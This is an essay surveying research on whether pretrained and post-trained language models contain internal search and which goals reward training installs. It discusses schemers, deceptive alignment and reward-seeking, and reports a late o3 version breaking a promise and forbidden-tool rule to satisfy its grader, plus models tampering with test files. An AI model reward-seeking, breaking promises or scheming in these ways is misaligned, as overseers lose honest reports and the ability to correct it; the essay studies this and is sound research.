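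Post-trained models are not pure predictors, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will give the model a simple probability problem, and if it lands tails, the user will ask it to write a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of this test, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had evidently changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's. But this doesn't require search, since a general bias towards outcomes the Assistant prefers would be enough to produce it.

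Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that a model may have to plan in order to imitate a planner faithfully. The more accurate its predictions have to be, the less it can rely on guessing from general patterns. Marks and colleagues describe persona simulation as a sort of "meta-agency" that a model can repurpose for different goals and beliefs. They expect post-training to reuse it instead of building new mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes.

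If simulating a character involves comparing plans against the character's goal, the model comes close to being a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. Describing a different character would give the same machinery a new goal. The remaining difference is that the model searches in order to predict what the character would do. Post-training reduces this difference, because the model plays one character nearly all the time and reinforcement learning penalizes that character's mistakes. After enough of this training, searching for what the Assistant would do to fix a bug is much the same as searching for a way to fix it. Imitation is therefore an alternative to internal search only when it involves little comparison of plans.

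Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. In what they call the operating system view, it does, and the network just runs the simulation. In the opposite view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training adds a simple router that chooses which persona to use. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might search its personas for an engaging one, even if no persona had that aim. If this search happened inside the network, it would be a very simple mesa-optimizer.

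However, a router doesn't have to search. In another of their examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching deceives the user with one fixed rule, although neither character is lying.

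Imitation works best on tasks that people have written about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that if a prompt calls for research better than any human could produce, an accurate predictor may infer that the research came from an AI and predict what that AI would write. Marks and colleagues think personas might also be a poorer fit for interpreting industrial sensors or directly operating hundreds of factories. They expect that much more post-training could create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a persona. But post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they had no impression that their account became less accurate that year.

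### Search written out as text

A model that reasons in writing can search even if each of its steps is simple. In the number game Countdown, for example, each step requires only a habit, such as proposing a combination of numbers or checking its total. The text records the combinations and the results of the checks, so the network doesn't have to represent several combinations at once.

The amount of search a model needs depends on how the problem can be divided into parts. If describing and checking a candidate takes 200 words, a model limited to 100,000 words can consider 500 candidates, which provides about nine bits of selection. Now suppose the problem has ten stages with eight options each. If the model can judge each stage separately, it can check all 80 options in 16,000 words and select one plan out of about a billion, which is 30 bits of selection. If it can judge only complete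 plans, the same 16,000 words provide about six bits.

Whether written search counts as mesa-optimization depends on whether one considers a single pass through the network or many passes together. No single pass has to search. Over many passes, however, the model fits the 2019 definition fairly well, because the network produces every candidate and every judgment, no developer programmed the procedure, and the result determines what the model does. Unlike with a network that searches internally, people can read the candidates, and the objective is often a sentence in the prompt that anyone can change.

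Written reasoning doesn't always control the answer, though. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its reasoning confirmed that it does, but its answer began with "No" before it corrected itself. A written search is useful only if the model acts on the result, and rewarding correct final answers should make it do so more reliably. It is less clear whether the reasoning will stay readable. Marks and colleagues think it would if the model treats the text as the Assistant's thoughts, but they are unsure whether models do.

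Models that reason in writing and use tools can now complete long tasks. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon defined in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer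 than the original ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A time horizon of 110 minutes measures how long a task would take a person, not how far ahead the model plans. The model may do the same work in many short steps, looking at the result of each one. Suppose a task takes 500 steps, the model makes a mistake on 1% of them, and any mistake it doesn't repair is fatal. If it repairs none, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, it succeeds about 61% of the time, without getting any better at looking ahead. Repairing mistakes this way is control in Demski's sense, and it could be enough for many long tasks. The time horizons therefore weaken the argument that long tasks require internal search, but they don't rule out that the models use it.

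METR's update also suggests where written search is weaker. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programmer can quickly test whether a candidate works, but no such test exists for a research idea, so the model has to rely on its own judgment. If that judgment is poor, considering more candidates doesn't help much. Poor judgment limits internal search just as much, because internal search also has to evaluate what it finds. Another explanation is that developers find it harder to reward good judgment.

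### Chess without a programmed search

Chess programs have traditionally relied on search, so chess is a good test of how well learned heuristics can work without it. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, a leading chess program, had estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in these positions, producing about 15 billion training examples. During play, the network estimated the value of every legal move, and a program chose the move with the highest estimate. The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

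A program outside the network still makes one simple comparison, picking the best of perhaps 30 legal moves, which is about five bits of selection. The program does not examine the opponent's replies. The rest of the system's skill is amortised optimization on a large scale, because the network was trained on the results of searches that Stockfish ran before the game.

A network without a programmed search may still look ahead. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, combines a trained network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network alone, using puzzles that it solved but a weaker network found difficult. They replaced the network's activity at one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. The most important squares often included the one where the player's move after next would end. A simple probe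 could also predict that move with 92% accuracy.

This is evidence that the network looks ahead along one good line, but not that it compares several. In 2025, Diogo Cruz extended the work and found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. The network would be closer to a mesa-optimizer if it compares those alternatives and uses the better one to choose its move. The look-ahead varied a great deal between positions, so the network probably combines it with direct pattern recognition. As with the Sokoban network, nobody designed this one to plan internally.

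Leela's network is also a useful test of the claim that imitating a planner may require planning. It is trained to predict the moves that a tree search prefers, and it has learned some look-ahead. A language model trained to predict the decisions of skilled people might also learn to look ahead. But chess has compact positions and exact rules, which make accurate look-ahead much easier to learn than it would be for office politics. The experiments also don't show whether Google DeepMind's network looks ahead, because it was trained differently.

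### Search supplied from outside

Developers can use a world model to train a policy that doesn't use the model when acting. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, learned to predict the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its policy first learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning in situations the world model generated, without playing the real game during training. The policy could obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. It explored alternatives during reinforcement learning and chooses its actions directly when playing, so Dreamer 4 contains a mesa-optimizer only if the policy network has also learned to search.

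Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, released in 2025, searches when it acts, using a procedure its developers programmed. Meta trained a network on over a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot arm's movements change what the camera sees. The user supplies a picture of the desired result. A program samples hundreds of possible movements, uses the network to predict the outcome of each, and samples again near the movements whose predicted outcomes best match the picture. After the robot makes the chosen movement, the program plans again.

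This let robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data, without any reward training. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, and longer tasks needed pictures of intermediate goals. The whole system is an optimizer, but the network only makes predictions, like the weather model connected to a program that chooses ships' routes. This design corresponds to the hard-coded optimization in the 2019 argument. Since the network receives no reward for good actions, training also puts no pressure on it to develop its own search.

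In the most recent example, a language model does the searching in advance and produces an ordinary program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and simulated robots. The code specifies exactly what each action does and what earns reward, so it is a world model that the agent can read. The agent wrote a controller, tested it in the game or simulation and revised it, with up to 1,600 attempts per task. The finished controller ran without the language model. The instructions forbade the agent to train models, so it could not use reinforcement learning on the task.

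On 15 of 16 tasks, these controllers beat a standard reinforcement learning method that has no world model. They usually needed far less experience to reach a given level of performance. The table compares the controllers with the fastest reinforcement learning method that Zhang and colleagues tested on each task.

| Task | Steps with reinforcement learning | Steps with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
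| Find a key and open a door | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Cross four connected rooms | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| StarCraft battle, 3 against 5 | 1,617,569 | 19,409 |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs | 633,333 | 529,773 |

The advantage almost disappears for the walking robot, which falls when its timing is slightly off. In a separate comparison using recorded data, the controllers averaged 59.9 on running and hopping tasks, against 80.6 for the best established method. On tasks with a robot hand, they averaged 17.4, against 34.8 for simple imitation of the recordings. Readable rules seem to suit problems that divide into clear steps better than problems that require finely balanced movement.

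Reading the source code mattered less than the study's title suggests. When Zhang and colleagues withheld it, the agent still had a description of each task and could test its controllers. Access to the code improved the average score on eight tasks, worsened it on three and made no difference on five. Even without the code, the agent beat the same reinforcement learning method on 15 of the 16 tasks. Most of the advantage therefore came from what GPT-6 Astra already knew and from its ability to learn from a few tests. This is a strong example of pretrained knowledge replacing reward on a new task, though GPT-6 Astra has had plenty of post-training on other tasks.

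Many of the controllers consist of simple rules. In one StarCraft battle, a ranged unit retreats if the nearest enemy that fights at close range comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few steps after the ranged unit shoots. The other units attack whichever visible enemy scores best on a formula that combines distance and health. In the recorded battle, this led all five to concentrate on the same enemy as if they had a plan, although no unit communicated with the others or predicted how the battle would go.

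Other controllers do search a little. In the battle of three against five, a retreating unit calculates how far each of four possible moves would leave it from every enemy, then takes the move with the best score. This compares predicted outcomes, though only one step ahead. In the four-room task, the controllers keep a map and plan routes through it. Those written with access to the code also use the rule that every internal wall has exactly one opening, so once they have seen the opening, they treat the rest of the wall as solid. They needed about 28 moves on average instead of 34.

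The agent did a larger search while writing the controllers. For one maze, it was not allowed to run the simulator, so it used almost four million recorded movements to fit a simple model of how the moving point speeds up and slows down. It used this model to predict how nine controllers would perform from 2,970 starting positions, and kept the one that did best under its least favourable assumption about the strength of the controls. As with the bottle cap, the search is finished before the chosen controller runs, and the controller brakes before corners without making any such predictions.

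None of these controllers is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, because the agent wrote them as code and no base optimizer trained them. The agent itself is a better candidate. It reasons in writing, proposes programs, tests them in the game and keeps the best. Its objective comes from a file that describes the task, so replacing the file would redirect the search. The coding agent is therefore an alternative to internal search, but it still depends on a trained model that can search by other means.

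### Where internal search would still pay

Fixed rules do badly when a situation differs from the ones they were written for. When Zhang and colleagues changed how much of the board was visible in the key-and-door task, the existing controllers went from solving every board to solving none. The coding agent then revised each controller once, without testing it, and success returned to 100%. Revision doesn't always work, however. After one revision, a StarCraft controller written for 8 units against 9 won 94% of battles of 10 against 11, but none of 27 against 30.

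The agent adapted by reasoning in writing, so novelty alone doesn't create a need for internal search. The need arises when new situations come faster than a model can write about them. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and its model writes 100 words per second, it has ten words for each decision, hardly enough to describe one option. If its heuristics are unreliable, comparing a few movements inside the network could be the only way to improve its choice. Comparing options can help a lot even when the heuristics are excellent. In Google DeepMind's tests of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, the network alone had a rating of about 3,055, and adding the programmed tree search raised it to 5,185.

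Long tasks favour looking ahead when mistakes are hard to undo or feedback comes late. A programmer can run a test, see it fail and try something else, but someone deciding where to build a factory has to compare the likely results beforehand. A model can make this kind of comparison in written reasoning instead of through internal search, if it has time. Long horizons also make search less reliable, because errors in the world model accumulate with each predicted step. Internal search is therefore most useful when the consequences extend beyond the next observation but the model can still predict them fairly well.

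Developers also affect how strongly training favours written reasoning. If they penalize long answers, training favours methods that use fewer words. These could be shortcuts like those in the artificial language experiments, or the model could compare options within a forward pass instead of in writing. Penalizing text that reveals a certain kind of plan could have a similar effect, because the plan may still earn reward if the model forms it without writing it down. This would be easier for a pretrained model that already predicts the results of several actions before writing about any of them. As long as the model can write freely, though, improving its written search is probably an easier way to earn more reward than developing a second search inside the network.

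## Which goal the later training installs

A search needs a standard for ranking its options, whether it happens inside the network or in written reasoning. A network trained from scratch with RL has to build that standard from features it learns during RL. A pretrained model already represents the result its developers want, many things that tend to accompany it, and often the process that assigns the reward. Later RL may only have to make the model rank its options by one of these concepts, which then becomes the mesa-objective.

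### Goals as pointers

In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a platform game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both rules earned full reward in training, so the reward did not favour either. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a similar example, in which a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another sorts by colour when the colours are swapped. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence. They compared over 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features influenced what the agents did there.

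A language model has more concepts that could become its goal. If developers reward it whenever its program passes hidden tests, it could come to aim for software that does what the user needs, programs that pass tests, or whatever the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards. Its pretraining text covers all three, so its goal can be a pointer, meaning a reference to a concept already in its world model. If the model had a million concepts, 20 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. Describing what a user needs without using existing concepts would take far more bits.

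When a network is trained from scratch, the simplest proxy has a large advantage, because the network has to learn the concept a goal refers to as well as the goal itself. Pretraining removes most of that advantage. This makes the intended goal easier to install, but it also makes it easier to install a goal about the grader, which an agent that knows only a platform game could hardly represent.

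In a talk, Evan Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. The candidates may be saints, sycophants or schemers, and all three can do equally well in the interview. Saints want what is good for the child, and sycophants want the child's approval. Schemers want something else, but they understand what the child wants and approves of, and act on both as a means to their own goal until they have control. Hubinger calls the schemer's case deceptive alignment.

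### Whether understanding comes before the goal

David Wheaton thinks pretraining makes schemers very unlikely, and he puts the chance that they arise by default in AI powerful enough to transform society below 1%. A schemer needs a goal about the outside world, concern for what happens after the current training episode, an understanding of what its developers want, and the knowledge that it is in training. Wheaton argues that the order in which these develop determines whether a schemer arises, and that the understanding of what developers want comes first, from pretraining.

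When reward then starts to make the model goal-directed, pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy will require different actions in some training cases. Gradient descent can raise the score on those cases by making the model pursue the intended goal, which the model already represents. The model's understanding of that goal doesn't have to be perfect. If its goal is its own mistaken idea of what the developers want, it has no separate goal to hide, and correcting the idea also corrects the goal.

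The dangerous order is for a proxy goal to reach far into the future before the model understands what its developers want. Wheaton doubts that training would produce this, because gradient descent makes small changes that help on the current batch of examples. A simple invented model shows the difficulty. Suppose a model gains 1 unit if it acts on its proxy goal now, after which training corrects it. If it plays along, it gains nothing for the T episodes of training that remain and 1 unit in every episode after that. If it values each episode γ times as much as the one before, playing along is better only when

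γᵀ / (1 − γ) > 1.

With 1,000 episodes left, γ has to be about 0.995, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 190 episodes. With a million left, the horizon has to be about 88,000 episodes. Lengthening the model's horizon from one episode to two, or even to fifty, gives it no reason to comply with training, so it earns no extra reward.

Hubinger starts from a similar premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. He assumes that training will eventually be so demanding that any successful model has to fully understand what its developers want. Such models can still differ in how they use that understanding, and he compares them to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible requires and studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal follows it because of what he expects to happen to him if he doesn't.

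Luther's kind of model needs a pointer to what the developers want, which Hubinger thinks is hard to get exactly right. "What the user wants" is close to "what the user asked for" and "what the user will approve of", and the pointer has to keep picking out the right one as the model's understanding changes. Each correction to the pointer also improves training performance less than the one before. A proxy goal, by contrast, may only need its time horizon extended beyond training. After that, a model that understands its situation can work out how to score well, and all its remaining errors in training disappear at once.

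Much of this disagreement is about how long a proxy's horizon is to begin with. Wheaton's argument is strong if the horizon starts at one episode and has to grow. But if reward gives a model the goal of producing working software, that goal has no built-in limit at the end of the episode, and training would have to add one. However, the pointer looks easier to find now than when Hubinger gave his talk in 2022, because developers can describe the intended goal in the prompt, as Wheaton points out, and current models are good at working out what a user meant.

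Later evidence counts against Wheaton's premise that a model would learn little about its own situation from internet text, because so little of that text would help it recognise that it was a model in training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that sometimes reasons, without prompting, that its actions may become training data and make similar actions more likely later. It does this in environments that mention neither training nor future models. In the paper's examples, the model seems to think that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers intended. So a model can be concerned about later training without having a hidden goal, though a model with a hidden goal would need the same kind of reasoning.

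### Simplicity and the nearest good goal

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the simplicity and the training path of schemers, models that behave well in training as a means to some other long-term goal. The simplicity argument is that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do this, so training that favors simple models can produce a schemer with the simplest such goal. A saint, a model that pursues the goal it was trained for, needs one particular goal, which may be more complicated.

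Carlsmith accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much, because the saving is small when goals are pointers. Even if a world model contained 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits would identify any of them. A schemer's goal could therefore be at most about 50 bits shorter than a goal of average length, in a network with billions or trillions of parameters. The schemer also has to use computation to work out how to behave in training, which a saint doesn't.

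Carlsmith worries more about the path training takes. A model could acquire an ambitious goal first and then learn enough about its situation to start protecting that goal. Or gradient descent could move the model from a flawed goal to the nearest one that earns full reward. So many long-term goals would earn full reward that one of them may be closer than the intended goal. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used the methods of the time to train goal-directed models capable of it.

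Pretraining changes the distances in this second argument. A pretrained assistant starts close to the goal "do what the user wants" because it has imitated many helpful people, so the nearest good goal may be the intended one. But the goal of winning the grader's approval may be close as well. Wheaton explicitly excludes models that aim directly at reward from his estimate, and most of the evidence from 2026 is about them.

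### How reward spreads a motive

The candidate goals are about equally simple, so the outcome probably depends on how often the model acts on each goal at the start and how well each one scores. The Price equation from population genetics describes this kind of selection. When offspring inherit a trait unchanged, it gives the change in the trait's average as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success.

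*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of offspring. In one simulation, reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions also had a second trait that was correlated with quality. GRPO made this trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation tracked the changes very closely.

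A motive can spread in the same way. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and that 60% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. The covariance between this habit and success is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the habit becomes more common even if the grader never sees it. Thinking about the grader may help only because it makes the model read the instructions more carefully, but reward still strengthens the motive along with the careful reading.

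The starting mixture matters too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model's alignment-relevant behaviour just before reinforcement learning does predict its behaviour afterwards, but reward can change how common a behaviour is dramatically. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward. In each batch, a behaviour's log-weight grows by

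κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the rest of the group, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. For instance, a motive behind 90% of attempts with an average advantage of 0.1 grows by 0.09κη. One behind 5% of attempts grows by only 0.025κη, even if its advantage is five times as large. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer". It gives developers a reason to care about which motives a model acts on when reward training begins, as well as which ones it understands.

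### Varied training and general motives

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Varied training tasks may create one such pressure. *Physics of RL* argues from a toy model that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

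To see why, suppose that training consists of 100,000 updates split evenly across environments. A habit that works in only one environment, such as "run to the right", gets 10,000 updates if there are 10 environments but only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment, such as "find out what the grader checks and provide it", gets all 100,000 in both cases. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, even when it is very rare at first. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in the initial frequency of that reasoning, since the boundary is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

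This argument resembles the 2019 argument that diversity favours search. In both, training favours a general solution because it can't tune a separate response to each situation. But the 2019 argument is about a model's procedure, while this one is about its motive. A model can seek reward without searching, for example through a habit of looking for test files, and a model that searches can have any goal. Together, the arguments suggest that varied training favours a general search procedure directed at a general goal. Pretraining makes both easier to assemble, since it supplies predictions for the search and, for the goal, the concept of a grader.

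Variety alone doesn't favour seeking reward over the intended goal, though, because "do what the user wants" also applies to every environment. The two goals earn different scores only when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, and in those cases seeking reward scores higher by definition. If this happens in one attempt out of 200, the average advantage of seeking reward is at most half a percentage point, but it is always positive. Improving the grader would shrink this advantage, while adding environments with equally flawed graders would not.

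Other general goals would do as well in training as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motives that training favours as strongly as possible, and that there is no particular reason to expect it rather than the others. The essay also says it is far from certain that any of them will appear.

### Testing successive versions of o3

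A model that pursues its developers' goals and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

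They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained copies of each version to predict them. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned from documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the copies had nothing to imitate. The measure is

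rate(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f),

where the rate is how often the model's programs contain feature f. Setting the two parties against each other was necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too.

For each version, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. From the early version to the late one, the average gap in the grader's favour grew in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's advantage grew only because later versions absorbed the documents better, since better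 absorption should have widened every gap. The increase was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some other tasks.

The largest effect was in a test of honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish its task without the tool. Some documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

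| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. So the evidence that it depends on the grader is mainly that it became honest when the documents led it to believe honesty would be rewarded.

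In terms of pointers, the experiment edits the model's concept of the grader and changes as little else as possible. If the model's behaviour follows the edit, something connects that behaviour to the concept. This is close to the strict test for a mesa-optimizer, in which someone replaces the goal and the same search then works toward the new one. But a model could also pass the experiment by habitually doing whatever it believes graders like, without comparing options. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking doesn't require search.

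Some of the written reasoning compares actions by their predicted grade. In one example, the late version considers admitting that it can't complete the task, predicts that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decides to break its promise instead. Højmark and colleagues picked the example for its clarity, so it doesn't indicate how common such reasoning is. OpenAI also describes elaborate reasoning about oversight by the end of this kind of training, and notes that this reasoning can be mistaken. A model may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

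### How far the o3 result generalises

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please one party each: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified the party each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the copy trained to please users slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because that copy's training had been the least successful. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing tests until the models learned to tamper with the test files. The gap in the grader's favour on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

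The main limitation is that the trend comes from a single training run. The tasks were also mostly short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody measured. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

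The result also leaves open why a model would side with its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, like Cotra's sycophant, or it might want to avoid modification so that it can pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these motives, so their finding isn't evidence for schemers in particular. It does count against the hope that understanding the intended goal is enough for reward training to install it, because the late version of o3 could recall that the leadership wanted honesty and still sometimes acted against it.

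### Wrong goals and wrong behaviour

A network can fail in an unfamiliar situation without having the wrong goal. In 2022, OpenAI trained a network called VPT to imitate people playing Minecraft, using about 70,000 hours of video. Then, in the game's survival mode, OpenAI rewarded the network for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. A network without pretraining learned almost nothing from the same reward.

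Two years later, Karolis Jucys and colleagues altered scenes in the game to test how the trained agent would react. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent punched the villager to death. It had apparently mistaken the villager for a tree trunk, which players punch to collect wood. Jucys and colleagues called this a worrying case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

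A simpler explanation, which fits the evidence at least as well, is that the agent wanted wood, as its training intended, but mistook the villager for a tree. An agent with no goal would also attack the villager if it had a habit of hitting brown objects under leaves, which it could have picked up from the human players. An agent that wanted to kill villagers should also attack ones it could see clearly. The failure depended on the clothes, the leaves and the villager's stillness, so it shows wrong behaviour and probably wrong perception, but not a wrong mesa-objective.

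The agent that ran past the coin is a similar case, because "run right" can be a rule with no goal behind it. To show a wrong goal, researchers would have to correct the agent's perception, or block its usual method, and see whether it found another way to the same wrong result. The o3 experiment comes closer to this standard. When the late version's belief about whether the grader rewards honesty changed, its rate of breaking promises changed too, and so did its rate of falsifying reports in a further test. A narrow habit, such as breaking one kind of promise, would not explain both changes.

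### Changing the concepts or their connections

If pretraining supplies the concept of a grader, developers could try to keep that concept out of the pretraining text. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, supports removing details of particular training environments and tests, which would make them harder for a model to recognise. Removing general knowledge about graders seems riskier to Puria. Models may now follow an automated grader literally only where they think one is present. Without the concept of a grader, the same rewarded behaviour might become tied to something broader, such as any authority, and spread to work that people judge. Puria considers this possible but not the most likely outcome.

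Developers can also use reward to strengthen the connection they want. In June 2026, OpenAI reported evidence that reinforcement learning on realistic conversations can train traits such as honesty and openness to correction. A model could still score well on such conversations because it has learned what this particular grader rewards. Researchers could check for this by teaching two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty, then comparing how often each copy lies.
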